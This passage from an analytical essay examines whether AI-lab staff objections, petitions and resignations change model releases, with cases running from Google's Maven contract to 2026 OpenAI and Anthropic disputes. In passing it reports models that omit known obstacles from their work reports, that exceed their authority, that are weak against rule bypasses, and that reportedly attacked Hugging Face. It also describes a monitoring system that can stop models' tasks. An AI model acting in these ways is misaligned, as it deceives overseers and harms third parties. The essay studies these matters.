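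OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November complicates this explanation, because the model had a fault resembling one of the two Jain had given for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. In early tests, it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals and said that it was investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI had also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' internal tasks and can stop them.

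GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, and its tendency to exceed its authority may have been the fault that mattered. Alternatively, commercial pressure may have made OpenAI more tolerant. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI could make this much easier to judge by publishing both models' scores on the same tests. For now, the measurements are the best explanation for the September decision, with bad publicity as a contributing factor, and there is little sign that anyone had to fight for it.

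### Successes mentioned in passing

Some of the better evidence that staff objections change releases comes from brief mentions in articles about objections that failed. Kahn and colleagues mention that, before GPT-4o, Murati had sometimes delayed launches when safety teams asked for more time, even though OpenAI's commercial teams objected. These delays meet the counterfactual test better than either adult mode or GPT-6.1 Astra does, because the commercial teams wanted to launch on schedule and the models would presumably have come out sooner without the safety teams' requests. But the article doesn't date the delays or name the models, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the claim.

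In 2020, OpenAI's staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use it, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who ended the relationship or why, but the order of events is consistent with Krueger having had some influence. OpenAI also faced far less public pressure then than in 2026.

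Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it, because it considered the system too risky, according to three people who knew about the process. Staff may have persuaded the executives that it was too risky, or the executives may have been cautious themselves. Google had no ChatGPT to compete with at the time, so it had much less to lose by waiting than it did when reviewers objected to Bard.

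### The cases together

| Case | What staff wanted | What the company did | Did the objection change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2020–21 | To stop a risky use of OpenAI's technology | Parted ways, then banned adult content | Plausibly |
| Bard, 2023 | To block the launch | Launched to some users | Probably not; earlier debates may have limited it |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More time for testing | Kept the date | No |
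| o1, 2024 | To wait until it was ready | Launched | Apparently not |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Attention to its odd tone | Launched, then withdrew it after complaints | Not the release, but probably the procedure |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Better monitoring | Carried on, according to the employees | No |
| Adult mode, 2026 | To drop the feature | Shelved it | Perhaps, alongside investors and the age check |
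| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No known dispute | Shelved it | Little evidence; test results explain it better |

The table omits Meena because no published account identifies anyone who objected, and it omits Murati's earlier delays because no one has said which launches they affected. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether a review was required, not about an employee's objection to a release.

The table includes only cases that outsiders heard about, and they hear about some kinds of case much more often than others. It is therefore weak evidence that objections almost never work.

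### How selection can mislead

Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections and 20 change a release. An employee who loses the argument has a reason to call a reporter, and if the product later hurts someone, journalists and lawyers will look for people who foresaw the harm. When an objection succeeds, the company may quietly fix the fault, leaving nothing to report. So suppose the press learns of half the failed objections but only 5% of the successful ones.

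| | Objections | Share the press learns of | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the release | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Did not change it | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 41 |

Only one of the 41 known cases is a success, or about 2%, although the true rate is 20%. The number of known successes also depends on luck. If the press has an independent 5% chance of learning about each of the 20 successes, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that it will learn of none.

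The bias could also run the other way, making objections seem more successful than they are. A company has a motive to announce its own caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and employment contracts can keep staff whose objections failed from speaking publicly. If the press learned of 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures, it would count 12 successes and 16 failures. The apparent success rate would be 43%, more than twice the true rate of 20%.

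No one knows how often staff objections change AI releases, and the known cases cannot be used to calculate a rate. They are more useful for showing how objections fail. In the known failures, the launch date usually mattered to someone with more power than the objector, and the objector rarely had a test result that the company had already agreed to be bound by.

### What data would correct this

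To show whether staff objections change releases, a company would need to record them before anyone knew how they turned out. It could log each one on the day it arrived, including those settled in a ten-minute meeting, since outsiders are least likely to hear about these successes. An outside evaluator could then pick entries at random and interview both sides. The evaluator should also examine some releases with no logged objections, to check whether staff had no doubts or had kept them off the record.

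Even a complete log would not show what would have happened without the objection. To find out, the executive who approves a release could decide twice, first after seeing the test results but before reading any objections, and again after reading them. If the two decisions differed in 6 of 50 releases, the written objections would have changed about 12% of them. Because the first decision would already take the test results into account, the comparison would help to separate the effect of the objections from the effect of the results.

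The comparison would understate the effect of the objections if the executive had already heard them in conversation. An executive who wanted to seem open-minded could also write a reckless first decision and a careful second one. An evaluator could limit both problems by collecting the first decision as soon as the results came in and comparing it with the launch plan staff were already following.

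## Petitions, refusals and resignations

A company can easily overrule one or two testers, but several hundred employees who object together are harder to ignore. If a company is willing to dismiss three people over a dispute, someone who objects alone will probably be one of them, while someone who signs a letter with 999 colleagues has a 0.3% chance of dismissal if the company picks at random. The company probably won't pick at random, so the organisers take more risk than the people who sign late.

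When many employees object together, the company also risks losing skills it needs. It can usually cover for one missing engineer, but if most of the people who know how to train its models left in the same week, the work would stop.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can complain and try to change it, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Petitions are a form of voice, and resignations are exit. A threat to resign combines the two, but employees lose that leverage once they leave.

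One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, switched to trucks first. The railways could rely on public money, so the lost fares didn't force them to improve either.

Resignations can leave a safety team with fewer critics. Suppose 8 of its 20 members think the company releases models too quickly, and 6 of them resign. If the company replaces all 6 and one of the new hires shares the concern, the team has 3 critics instead of 8. Each resignation may have been reasonable, but the next release will meet less opposition.

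OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Some may have had ordinary reasons for leaving. Leike now works at Anthropic and Schulman at Thinking Machines, another AI developer, so the industry kept their skills, but neither has a say in what OpenAI releases.

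Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. Officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War mostly kept their posts, and their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. Employees who found out wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when the New York Times reported on it in April 2018, and eventually about 4,000. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned.

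On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Maven is therefore better evidence than most cases that staff dissent can change a company's decision, because the executive who announced the decision attributed it to the backlash. "Backlash" could also include the bad press, but the press covered the contract largely because employees had objected.

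A smaller group at Google stayed but refused to do a particular task, a response that falls between voice and exit. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had declined to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's data from other networks. Google needed the feature to win sensitive military contracts. The refusal led Google to postpone it, but the company later sold an air-gapped cloud service.

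The larger protest also produced a rule against designing AI for weapons, which Google included in the AI principles it published a week after Greene's announcement. The company said it would still work with the military in other areas. Google let the Maven contract lapse as promised, but Palantir, a data analysis company, took over some of the work. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Acting as a group did not protect the roughly 50 employees Google dismissed in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

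Google dropped the weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That July, it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million. According to press reports in April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work shortly after hundreds of employees asked Pichai to refuse.

The Maven protest ended one contract and restricted Google's policy for several years. The contract was probably cheap to give up, since Google reportedly told staff it was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails suggested it might grow a great deal. By 2026 military work was worth far more, and Google's rivals were competing for it. Meeting the similar demands in the later petition would have cost the company much more.

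### The threat that restored Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

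The employees demanded something the board could do immediately, and they could leave together for jobs elsewhere if it refused. No petition about safety at an AI company has had both advantages. The employees also had money at stake, because the dispute threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The board was the only body inside OpenAI that could discipline Altman, and the staff forced it to reverse his dismissal. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal did not trace it to product safety, so the reversal doesn't show that the staff chose speed over safety. The employees also had a fair complaint about procedure, because they wrote in their letter that the directors had given them no written evidence for the board's allegations. They had not received Sutskever's document.

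Employees may use this kind of power to protect a colleague, a leader they trust or the value of their shares. If staff had more influence over releases, they might sometimes use it to speed one up.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI. Stan (2026) reported that 1,134 people signed it on the first day. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories, some of whom may have signed after the first day.

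The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They neither asked any company to delay a model nor threatened to leave.

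This was an unusual staff petition because some of the bosses signed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. The safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, relayed a rough count of who had signed:

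| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable and include people in sales and other jobs far from model training. Still, the overall share of about 4% is close to the just under 5% of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter. Employees could easily tell whether the Maven letter had succeeded because it asked one company to give up one contract, but it is much harder to tell whether "Pacing the Frontier" has.

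Mowshowitz thinks the careful wording was skillful, since people could sign the letter without agreeing on how serious the danger was or whether to slow down yet. As a result, the signatures represented less agreement than their number suggested. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote on the letter's website that the world had to coordinate to slow down if it was to survive.

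### What the companies did after the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the letter committed a company to very little, because the signatories were asking the government to act.

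In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four groups can see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise.

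The agreements changed OpenAI's conduct, but staff may have contributed little to the change. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies had voluntarily signed in September. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outside evaluators can also make training safer without slowing it down, so the agreements are only loosely related to what the letter requested.

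On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He doesn't mention pressure from staff. Since he had signed the letter himself, the delay may only reflect what he already thought.

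Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay to investors in a legal filing, where a false statement would be risky. Releases continued in the meantime, including new Claude models on 9 November.

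Staff influence on the language of the debate is easier to trace. The letter adopted Jasmine Wang's term "pacing", and Amodei used it in the titles of two essays calling for the industry to slow down. A shared term can help rival companies discuss a slowdown, but it doesn't commit them to one.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

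According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic for money, although he still owned OpenAI shares. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what a well-placed researcher expected than of anything Anthropic had done.

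Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company, so he can still argue about its next model from the inside. Coxon can no longer do that, but he can criticise the company without worrying about his job.

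Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the following day, and KJZZ reports that it caught lawmakers' attention. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the announcement, and both companies made their promises about evaluators the same day as the essay. The timing suggests the publicity may have helped, but the Hugging Face attack had already put both companies under pressure. Neither chief executive appears to have credited Coxon.

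### David Robinson

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, including those for 12 frontier models, and had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his argument that OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then improving the safeguards guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures get worse as the models become more capable.

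Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. According to 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), a Hungarian news report, he thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture, and that the incentive to change would have to come from outside. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his own.

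OpenAI replied that it paused training or held models back when it needed to, and that it was strengthening security and real-time monitoring. It had already cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, so Robinson's essay could not have caused that. He may have influenced the decision before he left, but no published account says so.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, a complaint similar to Robinson's. The state may have reached that view without him, since it also cited 80 incidents. If the case changes OpenAI's conduct, people like Robinson could still matter as witnesses, because they know what the company discussed before a launch.

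OpenAI also lost the person who oversaw its safety reports. A newcomer may write the next one just as carefully, but may find it harder to insist on a paragraph that executives don't like.

### Scarce skills

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. It cites an AI expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number has since grown, but the best researchers can still earn $5 million or more a year, and a company that can't easily replace them has a reason to listen to them.

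Staff may have the most influence before they join, because a candidate with two offers can choose the more careful employer without risking a job or forfeiting any shares. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. His account reflects well on Anthropic's own strategy, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

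Researchers lose some of that influence once they join. The Brookings commentary concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the money for training, and that companies replace people who leave, often with people who think much the same. A replacement can be less capable than the person who left and still keep the work on schedule. Anthropic probably lost little work when Coxon left, since he had been there for only four months.

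Company shares give staff a stronger financial reason to avoid resigning than to avoid asking for a delay. Suppose a researcher's shares are worth $4 million and vest evenly over four years. If she quits after one year, she loses $3 million. If she stays and wins a delay that cuts the share price by 5%, her whole grant loses $200,000 in value.

A delay may not hurt the share price. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The listing may make it easier for employees to leave, because they will eventually be able to sell their shares.

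Staff also have to agree on what they want. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (24 November 2026) reported concerns from more than two dozen sources about unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of these sources thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training. People were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

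Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what thousands of employees think. But if even the employees who worry about safety are divided, a threat to leave would be hard to organise. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly everyone at OpenAI wanted Sam Altman reinstated as CEO.

Automation could further reduce staff's leverage. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI. If AI agents can do more of the work, a company can lose more engineers before it has to delay a model. It would still depend on the people who choose research directions and can tell when the agents are wrong, but there may be few of them, and some are already executives.

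The Brookings commentary suggests that staff could elect a member of the board or form a works council, a body of employees whom managers must consult. Their influence would then no longer depend on being hard to replace, but they would probably need to bargain for these rights while companies still struggled to replace them.
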